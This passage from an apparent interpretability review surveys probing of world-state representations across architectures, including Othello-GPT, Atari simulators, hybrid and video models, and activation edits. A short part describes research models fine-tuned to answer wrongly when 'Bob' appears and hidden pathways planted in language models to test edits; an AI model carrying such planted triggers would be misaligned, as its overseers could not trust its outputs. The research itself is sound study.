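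Yuan and Søgaard come closest to this kind of transfer with board games. They fitted Procrustes maps between the last-layer activations of pairs of their seven Othello-playing language models, using 1,000 games as anchors. They also fitted maps without any paired positions, by training the map until a second network could no longer tell the two models' activations apart. The aligned activations were very similar, but this similarity is an average over whole vectors, and Yuan and Søgaard did not transfer a probe for a square on the board from one model to another. In games of random legal moves, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so all seven models learn to produce nearly the same output. Their last-layer vectors might therefore match because their predictions of legal moves agree, regardless of how they represent the colours of the discs.

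*MetaOthello* compares board probes directly, but within one network that had learned two versions of the game. The probe directions for the standard game and for a version with different capturing rules had a cosine of about 0.67, which rose to over 0.90 in most layers after a Procrustes rotation. The 0.67 is the more informative figure, since unrelated directions would have a cosine near 0 before rotation, but a rotation can bring even unrelated probes to an average of roughly 0.9. This is because a full board probe has 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares, and random directions in 512 dimensions are all nearly at right angles to one another, so two unrelated sets of 192 have nearly the same shape. *mOthello* (2024) proposes a stricter test, in which a board probe trained on games written in one language has to read the board from games in another, but this is also within a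 single model.

Other work uses models that see images. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks separately on different views of the same scenes, each learning to predict its own representation of what it had not been shown. They found that an approximately linear map W related the two networks' representations, so a probe a for the first network becomes W⁻ᵀa for the second. They warn that this can fail if W is close to non-invertible, if it doesn't hold for new data, or if the probe depends on features that W does not preserve. Although they call the networks world models, the probes they carried across were image classifiers. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) looked at five simulated control tasks, including pushing a block and moving a rope. Networks that learned to predict how these environments change tended to become more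 alike during training, even when they started from different image encoders. But the paper also found that architecture "imposes a strong constraint". It measured similarity by the overlap between nearest neighbours, which does not guarantee that a linear probe will carry over, as the last section explained.

Perhaps the most direct evidence comes from agents that have to act on the state. *R3L* (2024) used relative representations to join the image-processing part of one driving agent to the steering part of another. The combined agents could drive in settings that neither original agent had been trained in, though they did much worse on a version of the task that required slow driving. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) fitted a map between agents trained in the ordinary way. This worked better than joining them without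 a map, but in a moon-landing game the combined agents still fell far short of agents trained as a whole. Landing takes accurate information about position and speed, and such information may survive conversion less well than the broad categories that most transferred probes detect. The shortfall could equally come from small errors adding up over a landing.

None of these studies trains a probe for a board or a location on one network and tests it on another that was trained independently. The experiment would not be hard, since Hazineh and colleagues have already trained several Othello networks and a program can supply the true board for any position. A researcher could fit a rotation between two of the networks on unlabelled games, use it to transfer the probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and compare them with probes trained directly on the second network. Accuracy on the colours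 would matter most, because two networks that had merely kept their input could already match on which squares are occupied.

There is little practical need to carry a probe from one model to another. Alpman and Altun say that retraining is usually preferable when the original examples are still available. In their tests, a carried probe was worth no more than about 4 labelled examples from the new model on XSTest, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on the maths task. An Othello simulator can produce millions of labels for a new probe with little effort, and lists of cities come with their coordinates.

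Carrying a world-state probe from one network to another would help show how the two are organised. A successful replication shows that each network holds the board somewhere in linear form. If a rotation fitted without labels also carried the probe across, it would show something much more specific, that the two networks place the board in a similar position relative to everything else that varies over the anchors. A failed transfer would be harder to interpret, because a network can hold information that a transferred probe misses. This happened with both Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS, where only new probes trained with new labels found the information.

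## Where different architectures hold the state, and in what form

Training a new probe on each network avoids mismatched coordinates, but the researcher still has to choose which part of the network to read, when to read it, and what kind of probe to use. If the second network has the same design as the first, the choices that worked before are a sensible starting point. A different design may have no counterpart to the layer or vector that worked, and reading a poor substitute can make an easily readable state look absent.

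### Two simulators of one game

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two networks that simulate Atari games. Each learns to predict the next screen so that a game-playing agent can practise inside the simulation. IRIS converts each image into a 4 × 4 grid of 16 tokens, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens that come next. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. Its U-Net shrinks the image through four encoder stages to a small bottleneck, then enlarges it through four decoder stages. Skip connections carry detail from the encoder to the decoder, bypassing the bottleneck.

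Zhang ran IRIS and DIAMOND on 10,000 frames of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and took the true positions from the console's memory. In IRIS, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position did almost as well in the first layer (R² of 0.84) as in the best one (0.85). In DIAMOND, the same kind of probe scored as low as −1.45 in the early encoder stages. The score rose to 0.78 in the deepest encoder stage and 0.81 at the bottleneck, then fell again in the decoder.

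| Ball's horizontal position, R² | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DIAMOND, bottleneck | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| DIAMOND, one decoder stage | −0.27 | 0.91 |

A researcher who developed a probing procedure on IRIS alone might conclude that any layer will do and that a linear probe is enough. If they then applied a linear probe to that decoder stage of DIAMOND, they would conclude that the network does not track the ball, although a nonlinear probe on the same activations does as well as the best probe on IRIS. Trying every layer would avoid this mistake, but the comparison would still depend on the type of probe, because IRIS scores slightly higher than DIAMOND with linear probes and about the same with nonlinear ones.

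Zhang suggests that the bottleneck must hold an abstract description of the scene because low-level detail can bypass it, and that the decoder then mixes the two nonlinearly. But the architecture alone does not determine this pattern. On Pong, a simpler game with no bricks, a linear probe on the same decoder stage scored 0.95. A probing method tuned to DIAMOND on one game could therefore give misleading results on another.

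The paddle and the score can't help compare the two networks, because a linear probe on the raw pixels already predicts both almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9989 for the paddle's position and 0.9998 for the score. The paddle only moves along one row of the screen, so a weighted sum of the pixels in that row locates it. For the ball's horizontal position, the pixel probe scored −1.31, which Zhang takes as evidence that the networks extract something that is not obvious in the image. But a score so far below zero usually means that the probe has overfitted its training frames, and the ball is plainly visible on the screen. A nonlinear probe on the pixels would have been a fairer baseline. The untrained network is also a weak control, because the probe on it scored −1.14 even for the paddle.

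Probes on IRIS's tokens predict the ball's position with an R² of 0.83, and probes on its transformer raise this by only 0.02. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, the tokeniser is the part of IRIS that learned to locate the ball. Zhang proposes that the transformer works out how the scene changes over time, which probes on single frames can't test.

Zhang also edited activations in layer 5 of IRIS by adding αŵ, where ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1 and α sets the size of the push. Larger pushes changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between the size of the push and the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang concludes that the network uses these directions, but pushing activations further in almost any direction would change the output more, and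 Zhang did not compare these directions with random ones. Zhang also did not check whether the predicted ball moved to the position that the probe would read. DIAMOND was not tested this way, so the evidence that both architectures use a readable ball position is much weaker than the evidence that both contain one.

### Choosing a position and a form in a transformer

Even within transformers, the best position in the input to look for the state depends on how the input is written. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) studied networks that read chess games one character at a time. In the move "Nf3", which puts a knight on square f3, the board has no definite state when the network has read only as far as "f". The researchers therefore read the board only at the full stops in the game record. Linear probes there had an F1 score of 0.99, where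 1 means no missed or false detections, while a dictionary of features learned from the activations after the first layer scored 0.01. As in Othello, linear probes worked only with labels relative to the current player.

The useful layers also vary with the network's size. Cao and colleagues read activations after layer 5 of the standard eight-layer Othello network, where accuracy is high, but Hazineh and colleagues found that a linear board probe worked even on a single-layer network.

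In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly at every layer they tested. The researchers then checked whether the model represents opposite relations as opposite directions. At layer 24, the directions for "in front" and "behind" were about 84 degrees away from being exact opposites, but only 6 degrees away after the researchers projected the activations onto their main directions of variation. For "left" and "right", the mismatch was small both before and after projection, at 15 and 5 degrees. Even when a probe succeeds, then, how orderly the model's map of space appears depends partly on whether researchers examine all of its activations or a few selected dimensions.

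### Networks with a running memory

The linear-attention layers of Qwen3.5, which have a fixed-size state, are one kind of recurrent layer, and state-space models such as Mamba use another. Ordinary attention layers instead keep a key-value cache, which stores a separate set of numbers for each earlier token. *Priming* (2026) calls the cache "eidetic" (exact) memory and the recurrent state "fading" memory, which loses information as the text gets longer.

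*LinearKV* (2026) gives a common formula for the update,

Sᵢ = TᵢSᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ,

where Sᵢ is a matrix that holds the memory after token i, uᵢ is what the new token adds, and Tᵢ determines how much of the old memory survives. In Mamba-2, Tᵢ multiplies the whole matrix by a single number. In another design, Gated DeltaNet, Tᵢ = α(I − βkkᵀ), which can fade one direction k of the memory more than the others. Only the final matrix remains after the network has read a text. A researcher who wants to know what the memory held after the tenth move of a game has to stop and save it there, whereas a key-value cache keeps an entry for every move.

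The recurrent state is also awkwardly large for a probe. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) gives the sizes for Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. Each recurrent layer's state consists of 32 matrices of 128 × 128 numbers, a total of 524,288 numbers. A linear probe that classified one Othello square as mine, yours or empty from one layer's state would need about 1.6 million weights, compared with 1,536 on Othello-GPT's residual stream. A probe that large could easily memorise its training examples.

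Transforming a matrix's rows and columns separately reduces the number of weights. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) converts one model's memory into another's with a map of the form Ŝ = ASB for each matrix. This takes 32,768 weights, compared with 268 million for an unrestricted linear map. A probe of the form aᵀSb, with one vector on each side, would need only 256 weights per matrix for each score, although it could miss facts that the matrix stores in a more complicated way. The paper also notes that a map applied token by token, like most of those in the previous section, cannot produce a recurrent state. When the first model had no matching memory to copy, the researchers predicted the inputs that the second model's recurrent layers would have received, then ran those layers on the predicted inputs to build the memory.

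### Trying transformer methods on recurrent models

Recurrent language models, like transformers, usually have a residual stream, so a researcher can probe it the same way and ignore the memory matrices. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested how well this works on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design.

Researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM, a transformer of similar size, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They then trained linear probes on the residual stream, using only easy questions with "Alice", and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The better probing methods still recovered the correct answer with an AUROC above 0.70 in Mamba, as they did in the transformer, even though the model's own output was wrong.

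Paulo and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour. In the smaller models, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Adding a direction to the recurrent memory also worked, but doing both at once had less effect than the two separate effects added together. They suggest that a change to the residual stream already alters the memory. They also used the logit lens, which applies a model's output matrix to its intermediate activations to see which token is most likely at each layer. In Mamba's early layers, it mostly returned the input tokens. This was because Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out, whereas the other models in the comparison had separate ones, and not because Mamba is recurrent.

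These results are encouraging for replication, but they concern true and false answers rather than the state of an environment. The probes also did not read the recurrent memory itself. Other methods need more adaptation because they depend on attention, which a recurrent layer does not compute explicitly. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) adapts two such methods to state-space models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers still have to work out how recurrent states store and update information, and how to trace cause and effect from one update to the next.

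### Hybrids and mixtures of experts

Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 have both a key-value cache and a recurrent state, so a fact could be in either. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested the two separately by deleting one of them after a model had read a text. Without the key-value cache, the model kept to the right language, persona and tone but could not report the value that the text had paired with a particular key. It lost the language, persona and tone when the recurrent state was deleted instead.

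Purely recurrent models can do some exact lookup, but the recurrent part of these hybrids scored zero on it, apparently because the hybrids learned in training to use their attention layers for lookup instead. A researcher who had found a state variable in a purely recurrent model's memory might therefore not find it in a hybrid's recurrent memory, because the hybrid keeps it in the attention cache.

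In a mixture of experts such as GPT-OSS, the experts are alternative versions of the feed-forward step, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts' output always goes into the same residual stream, which an ordinary probe can read at every token, as Bakker and Louizos's newly trained probes did. Probing inside an expert is harder, because it has activations only for the tokens it receives. If the router tends to send certain positions to certain experts, the probe trains on a biased sample. Researchers can also probe the router's choices, which have no counterpart in an ordinary transformer.

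### Video models

Networks that learn from video may represent physical facts, such as whether an object still exists behind a screen. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed two kinds of video transformer. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict its own representation of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2 learns to fill in the missing pixels. The probes had to distinguish possible scenes from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or a cube turn into a cone.

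In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy jumped from about 50% (chance) to 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle third, and then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not reliably show one. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) repeated the procedure on a 12-layer VideoMAE and found a broad plateau that peaked at layer 5. A probe on the last layer, which a researcher might choose by default, would have understated what these networks represent.

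The results also depended on the form of the label. Using videos of a single rolling ball, Joseph and colleagues found that speed was readable from the earliest layers, but the direction of movement became readable only about a third of the way through the network. Direction was also spread over dozens of dimensions in activation space, which were almost at right angles to those that separated possible from impossible scenes. They conclude that, unlike a video game's physics engine, the networks do not keep one compact set of physical variables for every purpose.

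Joseph and colleagues left out diffusion models because these models spread their computation over many denoising steps, which makes it unclear which step to read. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, included one, LTX-Video, and probed it at ten noise levels. They read every model at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its depth so that they could use the same protocol for networks with different numbers of layers.

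They also compared a linear probe, which took the average of the activations over the whole clip, with an "attentive" probe, a small transformer that read the full sequence. In the table, the MVP score is the percentage of video pairs in which the probe classified both the possible and the impossible clip correctly. The IntPhys2 score is the percentage of four-clip scenes in which the probe rated both possible clips above both impossible ones. Guessing would give 25% on MVP and about 17% on IntPhys2.

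| Model | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 94.4 | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2 | 92.5 | 36.6 | 58.8 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0 | 89.9 | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 |

On MVP, LTX-Video ranks first with linear probes and last with attentive ones. On IntPhys2, the same switch moves VideoMAE from last to first. The IntPhys2 test had only 51 scenes, so its figures are noisy, but a swing of more than 40 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Averaging a clip discards the order of events, which matters when judging whether something impossible happened. However, Punzo and colleagues caution that some of the attentive probe's advantage may come from its greater capacity.

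The best layer for probing V-JEPA 2 also differed between the two studies. Joseph and colleagues saw accuracy fall towards the output, whereas all three of Punzo and colleagues' probes did best on MVP at the final layer. The two studies used different videos, so there may be no single layer where even one model best represents physics.

*Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) reports another reversal, between two networks trained on a simulated task of pushing a block. A linear probe read the block's angle more accurately from the original LeWorldModel, but a nonlinear probe read it more accurately from the newer, faster version. Readers who saw results from only one type of probe would get the wrong idea about which network had kept the angle.

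### Agents that plan with a model

Some agents have a component built to predict how the environment will respond to an action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed three such agents on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The natural place to probe differs from agent to agent. In TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, the probes read the encoder's output, which is 512 numbers in the first and 192 in the second. In DreamerV3, they read a recurrent state of 1,536 numbers that combines the current image with memory of earlier ones.

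Position was easy to read from all three. In most conditions, the probes' error was at most 7% of that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Velocity was harder, with errors of 3% to 22%, and agents trained on images did clearly worse than agents given the true state. A still image does not contain velocity, so the network has to combine several frames. When TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel received one frame at a time instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130% of the control's. For LeWorldModel trained on images, the probe was also given three successive vectors at once, because a probe on one vector could have missed a velocity that was readable from the sequence.

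A probe can read the current state accurately from a model that predicts future states poorly. To show this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built an artificial model that stored the state of the cart and pole exactly but added noise each time it predicted the next state. As the noise increased, linear and nonlinear probes kept an R² of 1, while an agent that planned with the model did worse and worse. They also measured how closely a model's predictions several steps ahead matched its own encoding of what happened. When TD-MPC2 learned the cart task from images, this match had an R² of 0.30 after ten steps, compared with 0.97 when it learned from the true state. The version trained on images still earned high rewards, because other parts of the agent made up for the poor predictions. When the researchers removed those parts and planned with the predictions alone, its reward fell to about 400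 out of a possible 1,000 or so, while the version trained on the true state still reached about 900.

### Seven language models on one game

Othello allows a cleaner comparison because every network can learn from the same games. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, of which four generate text with a single stack of layers (GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and three have separate stacks for reading and writing (T5, Flan-T5 and Bart). After training on nearly 24 million random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, and neither design was consistently better.

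Yuan and Søgaard used the maps between last-layer activations described in the previous section, fitted with and without matched positions. They chose not to train board probes, arguing that a probe can exploit spurious correlations and does not describe how a network arranges information as a whole. They scored each map by the average cosine between the mapped vectors and their targets. The table gives some of the results for random games, as percentages.

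| Pair | Map fitted with matched positions | Map fitted without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Bart | 93.1 | 91.3 |
| Bart and Mistral | 79.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5 and Llama-2 | 80.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama-2 and Mistral | 74.2 | 72.6 |

One study of models including Llama-2, Mistral and Bart concludes that they learn similar features of the board despite their different architectures. The similarity scores are high, but some are puzzling. Llama-2 and Mistral match least well even though their designs are very similar, and Bart matches Mistral better when the method has less information to work with. The models had trained on only 20,000 games each and still suggested illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so the similarity cannot depend on an accurate grasp of the rules. The study did not compare them with untrained networks, which also carry a record of the moves.

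The evidence that the models learn the layout of the board comes mainly from worked examples, in which the square most similar to a model's preferred move was often next to it on the board. This evidence concerns which squares are close together, whereas Othello probes support a claim about which player's disc is on each square. All seven models are transformers, so the study extends the Othello results to other transformers but not to recurrent or diffusion networks.

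### Several rule books in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato kept the architecture fixed in *MetaOthello* and varied the game. They trained eight-layer transformers on standard Othello mixed with one of three variants. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two trapped discs at the ends of a line. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Iago has the same rules as standard Othello but scrambles the names of the squares, so the same token refers to different squares in the two games.

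Iago tests whether the network's representation of the board depends on how the moves are written. Before rotation, the probe directions for the two games had an average cosine of 0.03, about what unrelated directions would have. After rotation it was 0.98, higher than the 0.68 found with shuffled probes and the roughly 0.9 that a rotation can achieve between random sets of directions. A second test is more convincing because it does not depend on probes. The researchers fitted one rotation to the network's activations for matched games, then gave the network new standard games and rotated its activations partway through. The network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, whereas without the rotation it had scored −2.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing evenly among all moves. The same rotation worked at every layer except the last.

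For the games with different rules, the researchers used the probes to edit the network's representation of the board. They added the direction for, say, "this disc is yours" to the activations and checked whether the predicted legal moves changed to match. Directions from the standard game worked nearly as well on the variants as the variants' own directions. So different games can share much of the same board representation within one network. This doesn't show whether separately trained networks would represent the board in the same way, since training one network on two games together encourages reuse of its parts.

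Some openings are legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The sharing was only partial, because the more likely a square was to differ between those boards, the more its probe directions differed between the two games. In the last layer, this likelihood explained 95% of the variation in how much the directions differed. A small group of components in layers 4 and 5 determined which rules the network applied. When the moves so far fit both games, standard Othello's share of the probability on moves legal in only one of them was 0.48. Steering these components in one direction raised that share to 0.68, and steering them in the other lowered it to 0.01.

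DelFlank's rules allow so many moves that a random DelFlank game soon stops looking like standard Othello. Out of 20 million such games, only about 19 would still be legal in both after ten moves, so a sequence that is legal in both is almost certainly standard Othello. On these shared sequences, a layer-5 probe for the standard board was about 99% accurate, but the probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate, even though it worked well on ordinary DelFlank games. Steering layer 2 towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%. Someone who had tested only the shared sequences might have concluded that the network never learned to track a DelFlank board, when it can track one but doing so on those sequences would barely help it predict legal moves.

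### When a network keeps only what its task needs

*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) gives a general account of such failures. Suppose a text describes which objects are in which boxes. A model that has to answer any question about the scene needs the location of every object, but one that only has to say how many objects are in each box can keep the counts and discard the rest. A probe for an object's location would fail on the second model, even if that model did its task perfectly.

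The theory behind this is state abstraction, from reinforcement learning. An abstraction groups states and treats the members of each group as the same. Li, Cao and Cheung distinguish three levels of abstraction by what two states must have in common to share a group. Their example is a planning task in which an agent moves objects along a row of five containers. The agent is standing at a basket that holds a creature and a letter, and the goal requires taking the letter out.

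| What the abstraction preserves | Two states may share a group only if | What it keeps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How the world works | every action gives the same reward and leads to the same groups of next states | the contents of every container, now and in the goal, where the agent is and what it holds |
| The value of each action | every action has the same best possible total reward | where the agent is, what it holds, what is within reach, and which containers it must still visit |
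| The best action | the same action is best | "pick up the letter, which is here" |

Only the first level lets a model predict the result of an arbitrary action, so only that level counts as a world model in the stronger sense. The last level is enough for a model that only has to choose the next step.

Li, Cao and Cheung trained nonlinear probes for the variables at each level in several language models. Some variables are easier to guess than others, so they rescaled each score so that 0 was random guessing and 1 was perfect. Llama-2-13B solved 3% of the planning problems before fine-tuning and 88% after. The models that could do the task tended to keep the variables needed to choose good actions and to lose those needed only to describe the world. Models that performed close to chance kept little of either. A possible weakness is that rescaling corrects for lucky guesses but not for how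 hard a variable is to extract. For example, the contents of five containers may be harder for a small probe to learn than the direction of the next step.

Othello is a poor test of whether a network has learned a general model of the game or keeps only what it needs for its task, predicting legal moves. Li, Cao and Cheung point out that the full set of legal moves reveals most of the board. A network that kept only enough to list those moves would therefore still have to keep most of the board, so a successful board probe does not show that it learned a general model. However, some discs have no effect on which moves are currently legal. Nanda and colleagues' probes read nearly every square correctly, presumably including those discs, which is some evidence that the network keeps more than the minimum.

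State abstraction could become an excuse for any failed probe, since a researcher can always say afterwards that the network didn't need the missing variable. To use it as a real explanation, the researcher should predict in advance which variables the task requires, then check that the network keeps those and loses the others. State abstraction could also explain differences between architectures. If a recurrent network trained to choose good moves and a transformer trained to list legal ones get different scores on a board probe, their training tasks could explain the gap even if both designs can represent the same things.

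## Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A network tends to keep the variables its task requires, but it may also keep variables that play no part in its output. A probe's score doesn't distinguish between the two. It shows that a fact can be read from the activations, but not whether later layers use that fact or how earlier layers computed it. Researchers can also miss an important variable because they didn't train a probe for it.

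### Readable but unused

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a language model is given an extra neuron that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's outputs, but a probe can read gender from it perfectly. Trained networks seem to contain similar unused features. The paper cites an example from Ravichander and colleagues (2021), in which a direction separates sentences by gender in a model that is matching verbs to singular or plural subjects.

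One way to find out whether a network uses a fact is to delete it. Elazar and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. If a probe reads a variable along a direction w of length 1, replacing the activations h with

h′ = h − (w · h)w

sets the reading to zero and leaves everything at right angles to w alone. If the network's behaviour changes much more than it does when the researcher deletes a random direction, the network was probably using something along w. A null result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the fact or make up for the loss in later layers.

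Deleting a direction can show that it matters to the network's output, but gives little evidence of what the network uses it to represent. A more demanding test is to change the variable to a different value and check whether the output changes exactly as predicted. Othello suits this test because a short program can list the legal moves on any board.

### Editing one Othello square

Li and colleagues took a partial game, read the board from the activations, and chose one square to change, for example E6 from white to black. Call the altered board B′. They then adjusted the activation vector x at the latest move in small steps,

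x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p is the probe, L is its error measured against the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. This is probe training in reverse: the activations change while the probe stays fixed, until the probe reads B′.

Editing a single layer did not work well, because the attention step in the next layer brings in information from earlier moves, whose activations still describe the real game. In one example, a disc flipped by an edit at layer 5 had flipped back by layer 6. The researchers therefore repeated the edit after every layer from the fourth to the last.

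If the altered board has N legal moves, the network's top N predictions should be those moves. Li and colleagues counted the illegal moves among the top N plus the legal moves missing from the top N, and averaged this total over 1,000 boards that can arise in play and 1,000 that cannot. Nanda and colleagues later ran the same test with a much simpler edit, which adds a multiple of the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer.

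| Edit | Errors per board, no edit | Errors per board, after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every wrong move counts twice, once for being illegal and once for the legal move it displaced. An error of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong move per 17 boards, compared with more than one per board without the edit. No legal game leads to the unreachable boards, so the network cannot have memorized their legal moves from training.

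This is strong evidence that the network uses what the probes read. Both teams trained their probes only to read the board, so nothing in that training favoured directions that would also change the moves.

Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could tell which discs the latest move had captured, with an F1 score of about 97% at its best layer. The first study had not looked for this variable, and a researcher who probed only for the contents of squares would not have found it. Subtracting the probe's direction for one captured disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network uses this variable too, though the edit works less well than the others.

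Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which variable the probe's designer chooses. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher would call the representation nonlinear when probing for distance but linear when probing for squared distance. Squared distance may be the more natural choice, since it is what Newton's law uses.

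### How the network gets the board

The edits show that the network's representation of the board affects the moves it predicts, but not how the network works out that representation. Othello-GPT can't replay the game as a person would, updating the discs after each move, because each capture depends on the previous board and the network has only eight layers for up to 60 moves.

Identifying empty squares is simpler than working out the colours of the discs. Some attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares to the current position, and a linear probe can then separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. For the colours, jylin04, Adam Karvonen and others argued in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", as the title puts it. They proposed that it computes the board at least partly with many separate rules, each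 covering a small part of the board. One rule might mark a disc on C4 as captured if the latest move was B4 and certain squares further along the row are occupied, while another handles the same pattern elsewhere. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, cite the post as evidence that the network's world model is fragmented.

Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs that the network does not rely only on its representation of the board to predict legal moves. They compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the top predictions were all legal. From about the 30th move, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the one at which the full board could be read, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required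 the probes to be correct only on the squares that make each move legal. Late in a game most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be playable, so the network may be able to predict legal moves with a shortcut based on a square's neighbours.

The network still uses the board at that stage, since edits after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. It seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. An edit can therefore succeed even if the network computes many of its answers another way, and two networks that pass the same test may depend on the board to different degrees.

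### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit is informative only if the network handles the edited activations as it would handle natural ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this condition can fail. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.4r from the centre. The researchers measured such departures from natural activations for three common editing methods on real networks.

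Some departures from natural activations are harmless because they don't affect the later layers, but others can switch on parts of the network that natural inputs never reach. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has four activations and three hidden units, and answers "A" if the hidden units sum to more than 0. The edit adds the difference between the average activations for A and B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

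| Input | Activations | Hidden units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

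Both edits turn B into A, but the first works only through the third hidden unit, which is inactive for every natural input. Its success is therefore no evidence of how the network recognises an A. Moving either edited vector to the nearest point between the two natural A's removes the effect, because that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores 0.

To find out whether researchers could detect such cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes ReLU(u · x − b), where u is a chosen direction, x is the input to a later layer, and b is slightly above the highest value of u · x on the test prompts. The unit therefore outputs 0 until an edit pushes u · x above b. The edits were meant to change a verb between singular and plural or a pronoun between "he" and "she". Switching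 off the planted units then showed which successful edits had depended on them.

Distance from the natural activations, the obvious warning sign, did not identify edits that succeeded through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, so these edits tended to be closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded properly. Liu and Chen did better by checking the later layers. They forced every later neuron to stay within its range on natural inputs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect remained. This worked well when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

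In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their natural range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when the researchers optimised an edit while barring it from the directions that carry the real signal, about 30% of its successes on verbs depended on such neurons. These figures may be too low, since the test can miss pathways whose neurons all stay in range. They suggest that ordinary edits are usually sound, and that an edit found by searching for success deserves more suspicion than one along a direction fixed in advance.

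The Othello edits are open to this objection, especially on boards that cannot arise in play. However, a hidden pathway would have to produce the right set of legal moves on nearly all of the test boards. That is harder than producing the right verb or pronoun, which a hidden pathway can easily do because there are only two possible answers.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

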